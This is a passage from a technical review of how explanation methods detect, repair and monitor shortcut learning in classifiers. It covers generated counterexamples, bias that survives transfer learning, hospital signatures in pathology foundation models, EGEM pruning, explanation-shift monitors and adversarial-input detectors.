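A later paper, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), questions whether retraining the last layer is enough. One reason it might not be is that a network can discard a valid feature before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore select features from all layers for the new classifier, and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

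### Generating counterexamples

Balancing the groups is impossible if one of them is empty, and the horse data may contain no tagged cats. Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates the missing pictures. Bender, Anders and colleagues first described the method in 2023, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) extends it.

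For each training picture, a generative model makes a small, realistic change that switches the classifier's answer. A teacher, which can be a person or another program, compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with the original picture's label. After going through the data set, the method retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

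In our model, the easiest way to change the answer for an untagged cat to "horse" is to add a tag, which raises the score from 0 to 3. The teacher sees that the animal is still a cat and labels it "cat". This gives the model a training example that the original data lacked, a tagged cat, without anyone having to suspect the tag beforehand.

Bender and colleagues compared this method with the others on five tasks: judging the brightness of a square against a misleading background, recognising smiles in photographs with a pasted copyright tag, recognising blond hair, finding tumour tissue in slides from different hospitals, and classifying ovarian follicles, where size is the shortcut. On the first four tasks, each method had 1,000 training examples.

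| Repair | Squares | Smiles | Blond hair | Tumours | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Worst-group optimisation | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Last layer retrained | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Projection | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Penalty on concept direction | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Generated counterexamples | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

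The figures are averages over four groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut is right in two groups and wrong in the other two, so it scores 50%. An average can also hide poor accuracy in one group. The 79.1% for blond hair could come from three groups at 100% and one at only 16.4%. The paper gives no worst-group figures and no separate measure of how much the repair reduces accuracy on ordinary data.

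Generated counterexamples perform best on four tasks. Bender and colleagues note that their method was at a disadvantage, since all the other repairs except plain data augmentation received perfect group labels. But its teacher in these experiments was mostly a second network, trained on data without the artificial correlation, and an engineer who has such a network could use it instead of the flawed one. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a careful human teacher could achieve. The researchers also tried a human teacher on the squares, with a weaker correlation, and found a clear improvement, though a smaller one than with the second network.

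A control with random decisions reduced the model to guessing, so the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from extra pictures.

The repair also depends on the quality of the generator. With three older generators in place of the researchers' own, accuracy on tumours was 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%, no better than without a repair. A generator can fail by changing the picture in the wrong places or by not finding a change that switches the answer.

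Some of the advantage over last-layer retraining probably comes from the starting model, since better features leave less for the generated pictures to add. On tumours, the gap was 6.8 points for a network trained from scratch, but only 1.6 points when both methods started from the fixed features of UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images.

### What the explanation contributes

Bender and colleagues gave worst-group optimisation, last-layer retraining, projection and the concept penalty the same perfect labels, so their comparison also tests whether explanation-based repair works better when the labels are equal. The concept penalty beat worst-group optimisation on all five tasks, by between 0.6 and 17 points. It beat last-layer retraining on four tasks and lost by 3 points on the fifth, blond hair. This is reasonable evidence that the explanation can improve the repair itself,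 at least with 1,000 examples and a strong shortcut. However, the evidence comes from one set of experiments, and according to the paper, the concept penalty needed an extensive search for good settings in at least one of them.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker when labelled data are plentiful. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 46.9% to 88.3% without using any explanations. The pixel penalty also hasn't been compared with an obvious alternative. An engineer who has marked every grey square could paint over the squares or randomise their shades, which might work just as well. Ross and colleagues argue that such edits have to be designed separately for each kind of data, and that a soft penalty tolerates imprecise marks better.

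Explanations can also supply the labels. Anders and colleagues use the clusters from spectral relevance analysis to label which pictures contain the shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues turned heat maps of the collars in CelebA into pixel masks instead of drawing the masks by hand. An engineer could use labels from either source to retrain the last layer without generating any more explanations.

The quality of such labels depends on the quality of the clusters. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on digits, each with a colour as a shortcut for one digit. Clustering revealed most of the shortcuts but not the one for the digit 8, although the network trained with that shortcut often relied on the colour.

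Explanation methods probably help most by locating the fault, because without that nobody knows which groups to balance or which direction to remove. An engineer who already has a few hundred labelled examples that break the shortcut should probably try retraining the last layer first, since it takes minutes on a single GPU. Generated counterexamples are most worth using when there are no such examples. Bender and colleagues found that their method still worked when the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in the training data, where neither last-layer retraining nor the concept penalty could be applied.

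## Faults inherited from a reused model

Most of the repairs above need pictures that contain the shortcut. An engineer who downloads a third party's model may have none, because the developer may keep the training data private and the engineer's own pictures may all lack it. On untagged pictures, neither accuracy nor attribution maps reveal that the horse model relies on the tag. Ashmore and colleagues left this problem of fault-free reuse open.

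### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

As the horse model showed, fine-tuning on untagged pictures leaves the tag's weight unchanged. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why this happens more generally. For a linear classifier with weights w, the gradient of the loss on a target picture x with label y is

∇L = (σ(w · x) − y) · x

where σ turns the score into a probability. Each update is a multiple of x, so training cannot change the weights in any direction perpendicular to all the target pictures. With 500 pictures and 2,048 features, there are at least 1,548 such directions, and a shortcut that lies along one of them survives.

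Deep networks are not linear, so the researchers tested them by experiment. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a network on the result, and adapted it to several other data sets that contained no squares. They then added the square to test pictures that the adapted model had classified correctly. Across the target data sets, the square caused more errors in this model than in models first trained on clean source data. The effect was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned all layers than when they trained only a new last layer. In most other architectures, it was even weaker after full fine-tuning.

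Adding squares to more of the source pictures made the source model more sensitive to them, but made no clear difference to the adapted model. An engineer therefore can't assume that a rare shortcut in the source data is harmless.

Salman and colleagues also added squares at random to target pictures of every class. This removed the fault under full fine-tuning but not when they trained only the last layer, possibly because the frozen layers mix the shortcut with a valid feature. If an encoder outputs a single feature h = shape + tag, no weight on h can separate shape from tag.

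The same thing happened with more natural shortcuts. In one experiment, people appeared in the source pictures of dogs but never in the source pictures of cats. After the model was fine-tuned on 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people, its answers still depended heavily on whether a person was present.

Salman and colleagues also found faults that nobody had planted. An ordinary ImageNet network associates a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence" and a yellow circle with "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 contains neither class, yet adding either pattern to its images pushed the fine-tuned models towards predicting particular classes. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were unaffected, so the fault must have come from the source model.

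### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many reusable models are now foundation models, which developers train on large, varied datasets, usually without task labels, for others to adapt. Such a model may have no class score for an attribution map to explain. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) explain the similarity between two pictures instead. The figures below are from the preprint, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work.

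If Φ(x) is the list of features that the model computes for picture x, the similarity of two pictures is

y = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)

The explanation method, BiLRP, applies relevance propagation to each feature k in both pictures and combines the results:

B = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of the first map by every entry of the second, which gives a score for each pairing of a region in one picture with a region in the other.

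Suppose a foundation model represents our pictures as Φ = (2a₁, 3a₂). Two tagged horses have a similarity of 4 + 9 = 13, and BiLRP assigns 4 to the pair of shapes and 9 to the pair of tags. A tagged horse has a similarity of 9 to a tagged cat, but only 4 to an untagged horse. An engineer can discover that the model gives tags more weight than shapes before choosing a target task, but only with a pair of pictures that both contain tags.

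Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, a medical version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with their captions. They combined COVID-19-negative X-rays from a large American archive with a smaller GitHub collection of positive and negative X-rays, much like the early studies that DeGrave and colleagues criticised. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's features had an accuracy, averaged over the two classes, of 88.6% on the combined data but only 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it misclassified 40% of the negatives as positive. Using BiLRP, they found that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive images as similar because both contained written annotations.

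The 40% figure is imprecise because the test set had only 25 negative GitHub images. The classifier's own training data also contained the shortcut, so the foundation model was not the only possible source of the error.

A second experiment compares three general-purpose foundation models with a network trained on labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching altered copies of the same picture, without captions. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's features to distinguish 8 kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy in percent.

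| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

BiLRP showed that CLIP compared garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck itself. Consistent with this, only CLIP lost much accuracy when every picture had a logo. For fish, the explanations showed all three foundation models responding to the people holding the fish. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on these pictures, but CLIP lost 2.7, close to the 2.0 lost by the network trained on labels.

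Kauffmann and colleagues trace these faults mainly to the training method. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match different crops of a picture, and they can often do this using only a person in the centre. CLIP benefits from reading text and recognising faces because captions often mention what the text or face identifies. If this explanation is right, collecting more data may not remove the faults.

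Knowing what CLIP relied on also let the researchers repair the model. They removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. Repairing the foundation model once is less work than repairing every classifier built on it. But the repair could harm a later task that requires reading text, and the truck experiment doesn't test for this.

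The same paper describes a fault that appeared when image quality improved. A simple detector of manufacturing defects compared images of products with images of defect-free ones, and explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. Better resizing software smoothed this detail away, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every image before it reached the detector restored almost all of the lost performance.

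### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and each laboratory cuts, stains and scans them a little differently. Foundation models for pathology learn from millions of these scans, usually without labels. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this training rewards a model for capturing any structure that recurs in the data, whether it comes from the disease or the scanner.

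A model can then use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives an example from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Each of its site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type, so the code alone is enough to identify the cancer type.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches of tissue from this collection, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. They compared each patch with its 50 nearest neighbours in the model's feature space and computed a robustness index:

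R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

If on average 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. The lowest score mentioned in the text is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre of 99.3% of patches, but the cancer type of only 83.0%.

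A model can encode the centre without this affecting any diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues also examined classification errors. They gave each patch the most common label among its neighbours, then looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong labels. If the centre were irrelevant, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

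A later, larger study, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and found robustness deficits in all 20 models tested. BIFOLD reports that the source hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026.

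Larger training sets help but have not solved the problem. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between a model's robustness and the size of its training set. But *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which features encoded the centre and scanner more prominently than the biology, whatever the size of the training set.

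Repairs after training have not eliminated the drop in performance across centres either. Kömen and colleagues standardised the colours of the images and corrected the features for differences between centres, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that a drop remained even when the two were combined. De Jong and colleagues had expected this kind of difficulty because patients differ between hospitals, so the directions for hospital and disease probably overlap. Some researchers now fine-tune the foundation models themselves to make them more robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) does this with ten models.

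An engineer choosing a pathology model can compare robustness as well as accuracy. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* ranked 20 models with a new measure and found similar rankings on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. More care is needed with developers' own claims, such as those of Aignostics, which uses PathoROB to demonstrate the robustness of its Atlas 2 model and whose researchers helped to create PathoROB.

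These studies mostly found the signature by predicting the hospital and counting neighbours, which requires knowing where each image came from. Attribution maps would probably have been less useful, since Bender and colleagues say these maps can miss faults such as sensitivity to colour.

### Reducing sensitivity to everything unchecked

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) proposes a repair for downloaded models whose predictions and explanations showed no faults when an engineer checked them on clean pictures. The method, explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM), preserves what the model does on those pictures and makes it less sensitive to everything else.

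It works on one layer at a time. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ its weight to unit j in the next layer, and dⱼ a factor for how strongly the output depends on unit j. In gradient times input, the contribution that passes from i to j is aᵢwᵢⱼdⱼ. If vᵢⱼ is the original weight, EGEM chooses the new weight wᵢⱼ to minimise

E[(aᵢwᵢⱼdⱼ − aᵢvᵢⱼdⱼ)²] + λ · E[(wᵢⱼdⱼ)²]

where E is the average over the checked pictures. The first term keeps the explanations close to the original ones. The second penalises the response to unit i even if the unit is never active, because aᵢ does not appear in it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

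wᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢ²dⱼ²] / (E[aᵢ²dⱼ²] + λ · E[dⱼ²])

If aᵢ and dⱼ are independent, dⱼ cancels out. The repair then amounts to multiplying each activation by

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

With λ = 0.1 and a set of untagged horses, the shape is always present, so E[a₁²] = 1 and it keeps 1/1.1 = 0.91 of its weight. The tag never appears, so its weight falls to 0. The score changes from 2a₁ + 3a₂ to 1.82a₁, and a tagged cat now scores 0 instead of 3. An untagged horse scores 1.82, just below the cut-off of 2, so the engineer has to lower the cut-off slightly.

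Like pruning by relevance, EGEM suppresses valid features that are rare. A feature that equals 1 in 1% of the pictures and 0 in the rest has E[a²] = 0.01, and keeps only 0.01/0.11 = 0.09 of its weight. If that feature detects horses lying down, the model will barely be able to use it. This is a serious drawback for safety, where rare conditions often matter most, so the checked pictures have to cover the conditions in which the model will be used.

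The final formula uses only average squared activations, not attributions, so it can be calculated without explanations. Explanations justify the formula and can help a person decide which pictures to include.

### When units respond to several features

EGEM works poorly if the same units detect both the horse and the tag. Suppose a₁ measures the horse and a₂ measures the tag, and the network has units n₁ = a₁ + a₂ and n₂ = a₁ − a₂, with the original score f = 2.5n₁ − 0.5n₂. Both units are equally active on untagged horses, so EGEM shrinks their weights by the same factor and the tag keeps its relative influence.

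Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed PCA-EGEM, which first finds the principal components of the activations, the perpendicular directions in which the checked pictures vary most. It subtracts the average activation, multiplies each component hₖ by

cₖ = E[hₖ²] / (E[hₖ²] + λ)

and converts the result back to the original units. In our example, with equal numbers of untagged horses and cats, n₁ and n₂ always rise and fall together. The component for their difference never varies, so PCA-EGEM removes it. The table gives the scores with λ = 0.1.

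| Picture | Original | EGEM | PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged horse | 2 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| Tagged horse | 5 | 4.17 | 1.83 |
| Tagged cat | 3 | 2.50 | 0.17 |
| Untagged cat | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

PCA-EGEM removes the tag completely only because the tag's direction is perpendicular to the shape's. If the two directions overlapped, it would keep part of the tag.

EGEM and PCA-EGEM may also handle hospital signatures differently. If all the checked slides come from one hospital, units that detect its signature are always active, and EGEM keeps them. PCA-EGEM would fix a constant signature at its average value, so a new hospital's stain would have less effect. Linhardt and colleagues did not test this on pathology models.

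### Results on hidden shortcuts

The main experiments gave each method 700 correctly classified clean pictures per class, repeating pictures when a class had too few. The researchers then added the shortcut to every test picture of every class. The table's last column shows PCA-EGEM's results on these altered pictures.

| Task | Shortcut | Share of the affected class in training | PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
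| Digits | Three pixels in a corner | 70% | Almost as accurate as on clean pictures |
| Skin lesions | Coloured patch | 1.5% | More than 10 points better than the original |
| Cartons | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | Best method in two of three comparisons |
| Mountain bikes | Grey frame | 2.8% | No gain |

The original model lost about 30% of its accuracy on the altered digits. Every repair worked well on those digits, including retraining the last layer, so the skin lesions are a better test. PCA-EGEM was the only method to gain more than 10 points on the lesions. Retraining the whole network improved accuracy on clean pictures but hardly changed it on pictures with the patch. This fits the finding by Salman and colleagues that a shortcut can survive when the target data do not contain it.

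For mountain bikes, no method improved on the original model. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the frame had so little effect that the damage to valid features outweighed the benefit of removing it.

PCA-EGEM also worked on text. The researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to 25% of the positive film reviews in a training set. When they added it to every test review, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. The repaired classifier reached 88.8% on these reviews and 90.1% on normal ones.

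In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the shortcut was and could keep it out of the pictures or reviews they used for the repair. The results therefore support the pruning rule, but give little evidence about whether an engineer could assemble a clean set by looking at explanations.

In a test on CelebA, researchers repaired a blond-hair classifier using 200 correctly classified pictures per class whose explanations lay mostly on the hair. The repaired model relied less on collars and recognized more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties. It recognized fewer blond people than before in blurry pictures and among those wearing hats, where the hair is hard to see and the model must rely on weaker cues.

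### Choosing the strength without seeing the fault

As with the pixel penalty, validation accuracy is a poor guide to the right λ, because removing an unseen shortcut does not improve accuracy on clean pictures. Once the cut-off is adjusted, 2a₁ + 3a₂ and 1.82a₁ give the same answers on every untagged picture. In a real network, stronger pruning usually also damages some valid features, so choosing λ by clean accuracy favours little or no pruning.

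Linhardt and colleagues instead limit how much accuracy the engineer may lose. They use the strongest pruning that keeps accuracy on clean validation pictures within 5% of the original, and recommend a limit between 1% and 5%. The best limit differed between tasks, and they based the recommendation on experiments where they could measure the effect on the shortcut. An engineer who does not know what fault the model has, if any, cannot measure this effect and may give up accuracy to remove a shortcut that does not exist.

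Fewer checked pictures make this loss larger. With as few as 25 per class, PCA-EGEM still often improved accuracy on pictures with the shortcut, but accuracy on clean pictures tended to fall because the small sample lacked features that the model needed.

Linhardt and colleagues also suggest keeping the original model and comparing its answers with the repaired model's during use. In the first horse example, the two models' scores differ by 0.18 on an untagged horse and by 3 on a tagged cat. A large difference does not show which model is right, since a rare valid feature could also cause it, but it identifies a specific picture for the engineer to examine.

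## Monitoring shifted and adversarial inputs with explanations

Engineers can compare an original model's answers with those of a repaired model during use because the comparison needs no labels. Most monitoring also has to work without labels. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and its model can lose accuracy for all that time without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore monitor what they can see at once, usually the inputs and the predictions. Some researchers have proposed monitoring explanations as well.

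### Detecting a shift in explanations

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for tabular data. The engineer computes SHAP values for held-out examples from the original data and for a batch of new data, then trains a second classifier, usually a logistic regression, to predict from an example's SHAP values which set it came from. The classifier's AUC (the same measure as the AUROC) measures the size of the shift, with 0.5 meaning no detectable change. Its coefficients show which features' contributions have changed.

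For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average in the original data. If the model ignores a feature, wᵢ is 0 and the SHAP value stays at 0 whatever happens to that feature. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this with boosted decision trees by shifting a feature that had no bearing on the target. A test on the raw inputs reported a change, while tests on the predictions and the SHAP values did not. The model's behaviour had not changed, so the raw-input test was a false alarm.

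The SHAP values also revealed a change in the relationship between two features. The features kept their individual distributions but became slightly correlated (0.2 instead of 0), and the model predicted their product. Tests on the SHAP values detected the change (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷), while tests on each input did not (p = 0.33 and 0.60). In a similar experiment where the correlation increased gradually, the explanation monitor's reading tracked it closely (Pearson 0.99), while the same kind of classifier on the raw inputs tracked it only weakly (0.18).

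Some of that advantage probably comes from the choice of classifier. A logistic regression weighs each input separately, so it can't detect a change in how two inputs vary together. The SHAP values of the two features add up to the product of the features minus a constant, and the average of that product rises. A more flexible classifier might well have found the correlation in the raw inputs. Measuring the distance between the old and new predictions also came close, at 0.97.

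The method cannot detect a change in the labels alone. Suppose the correct output changes from 2x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + 2x₂, while the inputs stay the same. The model still computes 2x₁ + x₂, so its SHAP values keep their distribution and the AUC stays at 0.5. But its predictions are now off by x₁ − x₂, which raises the mean squared error by 2 if the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

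The method can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. In another of the paper's examples, the right answer is always x₁ + x₂ and the model has learnt this. Originally x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data the ranges are swapped, and the model is as accurate as before. But the SHAP values of x₁ shift from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, so the classifier can separate the original data from the new data perfectly.

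With a fixed model and baseline, SHAP values depend only on the inputs, so a monitor that uses them can't detect anything that is absent from the inputs. It can discard changes that the model ignores and make the others easier to find. Claims for the method have become more modest since the workshop version, *Explanation Shift* (2022), which presented it as a better indicator of changes in predictive performance. In a later preprint, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) said that it can't predict a loss of performance, and the published version claims only that it detects changes in the model's behaviour.

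### Comparisons with simpler monitors

To test the method on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained income classifiers on records of white people and then added a growing share of records from an ethnic group they had left out. Ethnicity was not a feature. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each monitor's reading and the new group's share.

| What the monitor compares | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
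|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Raw inputs, feature by feature | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Raw inputs, with a classifier | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by distance | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The simple test on raw inputs did as well as the explanations. These correlations also don't measure whether the shift did any harm. The better argument for using explanations here is that they help diagnose the shift. A model trained on data from California in 2014 had its largest explanation shift in Puerto Rico in 2018, and the monitor's coefficients identified place of birth as the main reason. An engineer can investigate a specific feature more easily than an alarm that gives no reason.

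The AUC is a rough measure of the shift's size, because it depends on the second classifier. For one boosted-tree model and one shift, six choices of second classifier gave AUCs from 0.546 to 0.606. AUCs from the same set-up are comparable over time, but an alarm threshold fixed for one set-up would not carry over to another. The AUC also depends on the monitored model, as it should. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis on the same method, a shift that affected complex models did not affect decision trees of depth 1 or 2.

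All of these comparisons come from the method's own developers. The closest independent test uses graphs instead of tables and a different statistic. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested whether explanations change early enough to serve as a warning. Their synthetic graphs contained two patterns, A and B, either of which was enough for a correct classification. If A slowly disappears, the model can still use B, so the explanation moves from A to B while the model's answers are still correct.

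The model gave sets of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Steps were counted from the monitor's alarm to the point where this guarantee failed. The main monitor tracks how much importance the explanation still gives to the kinds of connection that mattered originally. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Change to the graphs | Median warning in steps |
|---|---|
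| A's nodes removed gradually | 13 |
| A's connections thinned out | 9 |
| A removed while irrelevant connections appear | 8 |
| A's connections rerouted through new nodes | −14 (alarm too late) |
| A and B destroyed together | −1 |
| Background connections become denser | No alarm, though the guarantee failed in every run |
| Harmless new connections | No alarm |

A second monitor, which tracks how importance is spread across types of connection, did give a warning in the rerouting case, but the researchers added it after seeing the first results. The warning also depended on the model having a fallback. When A's nodes disappeared, the median warning was 29 steps for the 18 models that remained accurate without A, and there was no useful warning for the other 12.

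Simpler monitors that used only graph structure also did well. With every alarm threshold set to avoid false alarms on harmless changes, one gave a median warning of 8 steps, compared with 3 for the main explanation monitor. Both structural monitors also caught the denser background in at least 97% of runs. But on real transaction networks they raised false alarms when nothing had changed, while the explanation monitor raised none in 15 runs. Szandala and Raczkowski conclude that engineers should use both kinds together, which seems right because they fail in different ways.

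### Recognising unfamiliar images

The monitors above check a whole batch or stream of data, but out-of-distribution detection checks each input separately, so a system can refuse to answer or pass the case to a person. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* by training sparse autoencoders on several layers of an image classifier without changing the classifier.

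For each class c and layer l, they store the average feature vector μ of the training images. A new image gets a predicted class and a feature vector z in each layer, and its score is the average similarity over the layers L:

S = (1/|L|) · Σ_l cos(z_l, μ_c,l)

An image that scores below a threshold counts as unfamiliar. In the horse model, suppose the autoencoder separates shape from tag and a fifth of the training horses carry tags, so that μ = (1, 0.2). An untagged horse scores 0.98 and a tagged horse 0.83. The tagged cat, which the model misclassifies as a horse, scores only 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch the error. But if every training horse carried a tag, μ would be (1, 1), and the tagged cat and the untagged horse would both score 0.71, so the detector could not catch the shortcut error without also flagging the untagged horse.

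The experiments used ImageNet as the familiar data. The table gives the average AUROC in percent, followed by the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones (lower is better).

| Detector | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 92.4 / 26.4 | 89.6 / 30.5 |
| VIM (combines features and outputs) | 89.3 / 36.0 | 89.3 / 29.3 |
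| Mahalanobis distance between features | 89.4 / 35.2 | 74.0 / 57.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4 / 37.1 | 87.2 / 34.1 |
| Energy score (uses outputs only) | 70.8 / 90.5 | 87.1 / 40.0 |

The improvement is clear for the transformer and negligible for ResNet-50. It comes mostly from images that look nothing like those in ImageNet, such as handwritten digits (98.6, against 94.7 for the best other detector) and COVID-19 X-rays (98.1 against 96.1). On SSB-Hard, the most difficult set, the method tied with the best alternative on the transformer, at 72.6, and scored 8 points below the best alternative on ResNet-50. Karmacharya and colleagues also report that the method had the best average for familiar classes under changed conditions, such as corrupted images.

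Some of the benefit comes from using several layers, which doesn't require an autoencoder. Nearest-neighbour detection gained even more from the extra layers but remained less accurate overall.

The score does not use the human-readable feature names. GPT-5.5 named each feature from the images that activated it most, then judged whether the active features fitted a test image. They fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, particularly in later layers. The names could help an engineer understand an alarm, but the same language model wrote and checked them, so a check by people would be more convincing. Choi and colleagues (2023) instead use concepts to explain the decisions of an existing detector.

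### Detecting adversarial inputs

An adversarial change too small to notice in an image can still greatly alter its attribution map. *ML-LOO* (2019) removes features one at a time, records how the output changes, and summarises the resulting attributions with simple statistics. Adversarial images near the boundary between two classes have different statistics from ordinary images. When it used attributions from several layers, the method outperformed other leading detectors on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

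Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, mask the features with the highest attributions and check whether the label changes. It tends to change for adversarial images but not for ordinary ones. Suppose a classifier needs a score of at least 2 to label an image a horse, and a real horse provides five cues worth 1 each. Masking one cue leaves 4, so the label stays the same. If an attacker has added a single false cue worth 3 to an image of a cat, masking it leaves 0, and the classifier no longer labels the cat a horse.

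But an attacker who knows about this check could spread the same 3 points over six weak cues, and masking one would leave 2.5. More generally, the attacker can search for a change that misleads both the classifier and the detector. These two papers mostly use standard attacks that target only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors in 2017 by designing attacks against each one, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did the same to thirteen newer defences in 2020. Neither study included the two attribution-based detectors, but there is little reason to expect them to be exceptions. Attribution maps may even make the attack easier, since *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that most interpretability methods are unstable under small changes to the input. Such a detector is probably still useful against attackers who don't know it exists.

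### Readable gradients and robust models

Instead of detecting adversarial inputs, engineers can train the model to be less sensitive to them. Input-gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the ordinary loss L:

L + λ · ‖∇ₓL‖²

A small change δ to the input changes the loss by about δ · ∇ₓL. If the length of δ is at most ε, the loss can rise by at most about ε‖∇ₓL‖, so a smaller gradient limits the increase. The penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* shrinks the gradient only for features that a person has marked. Ross and Doshi-Velez 

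penalized the gradient for all input features in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients* (2018). Their networks resisted adversarial images made for other models. When attacks on the networks themselves succeeded, people found the resulting mistakes more understandable.

Adversarial training goes further by searching for the worst small change to each training image and training on that. Networks trained this way also tend to have gradient maps in which a person can recognise the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why. Take a linear classifier that decides by the sign of x · z. Its gradient is z, and the smallest change that flips its answer on input x has length

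ρ = |x · z| / ‖z‖

This is also their measure of alignment, or how closely the gradient resembles the input. For x = (3, 4), a classifier with z = (3, 4) has ρ = 5, and one with z = (1, 0) has ρ = 3. The first is more robust, and its gradient equals the input.

Real networks also have constant terms, which weaken this link. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with different strengths of the gradient penalty and measured the smallest input change that fooled each one. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. Within a single ImageNet network, however, robustness and alignment showed no visible correlation across images. An engineer therefore can't tell from a clear map that a particular prediction is hard to overturn.

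A clear saliency map doesn't show that the model uses the right features. Suppose a linear model tells horses from cats using shape, which is 1 for a horse and −1 for a cat, and a tag, which is 1 if present and −1 if absent. It predicts "horse" when the weighted sum is above zero, and ρ is the distance from an input to that decision boundary. On a tagged horse, a sound model with weights (2, 0) has ρ = 1, while a flawed model with weights (2, 3) has ρ = 1.39. The flawed model is therefore more robust and better aligned on this picture, but it classifies a tagged cat as a horse because it gives the tag more weight than the shape.

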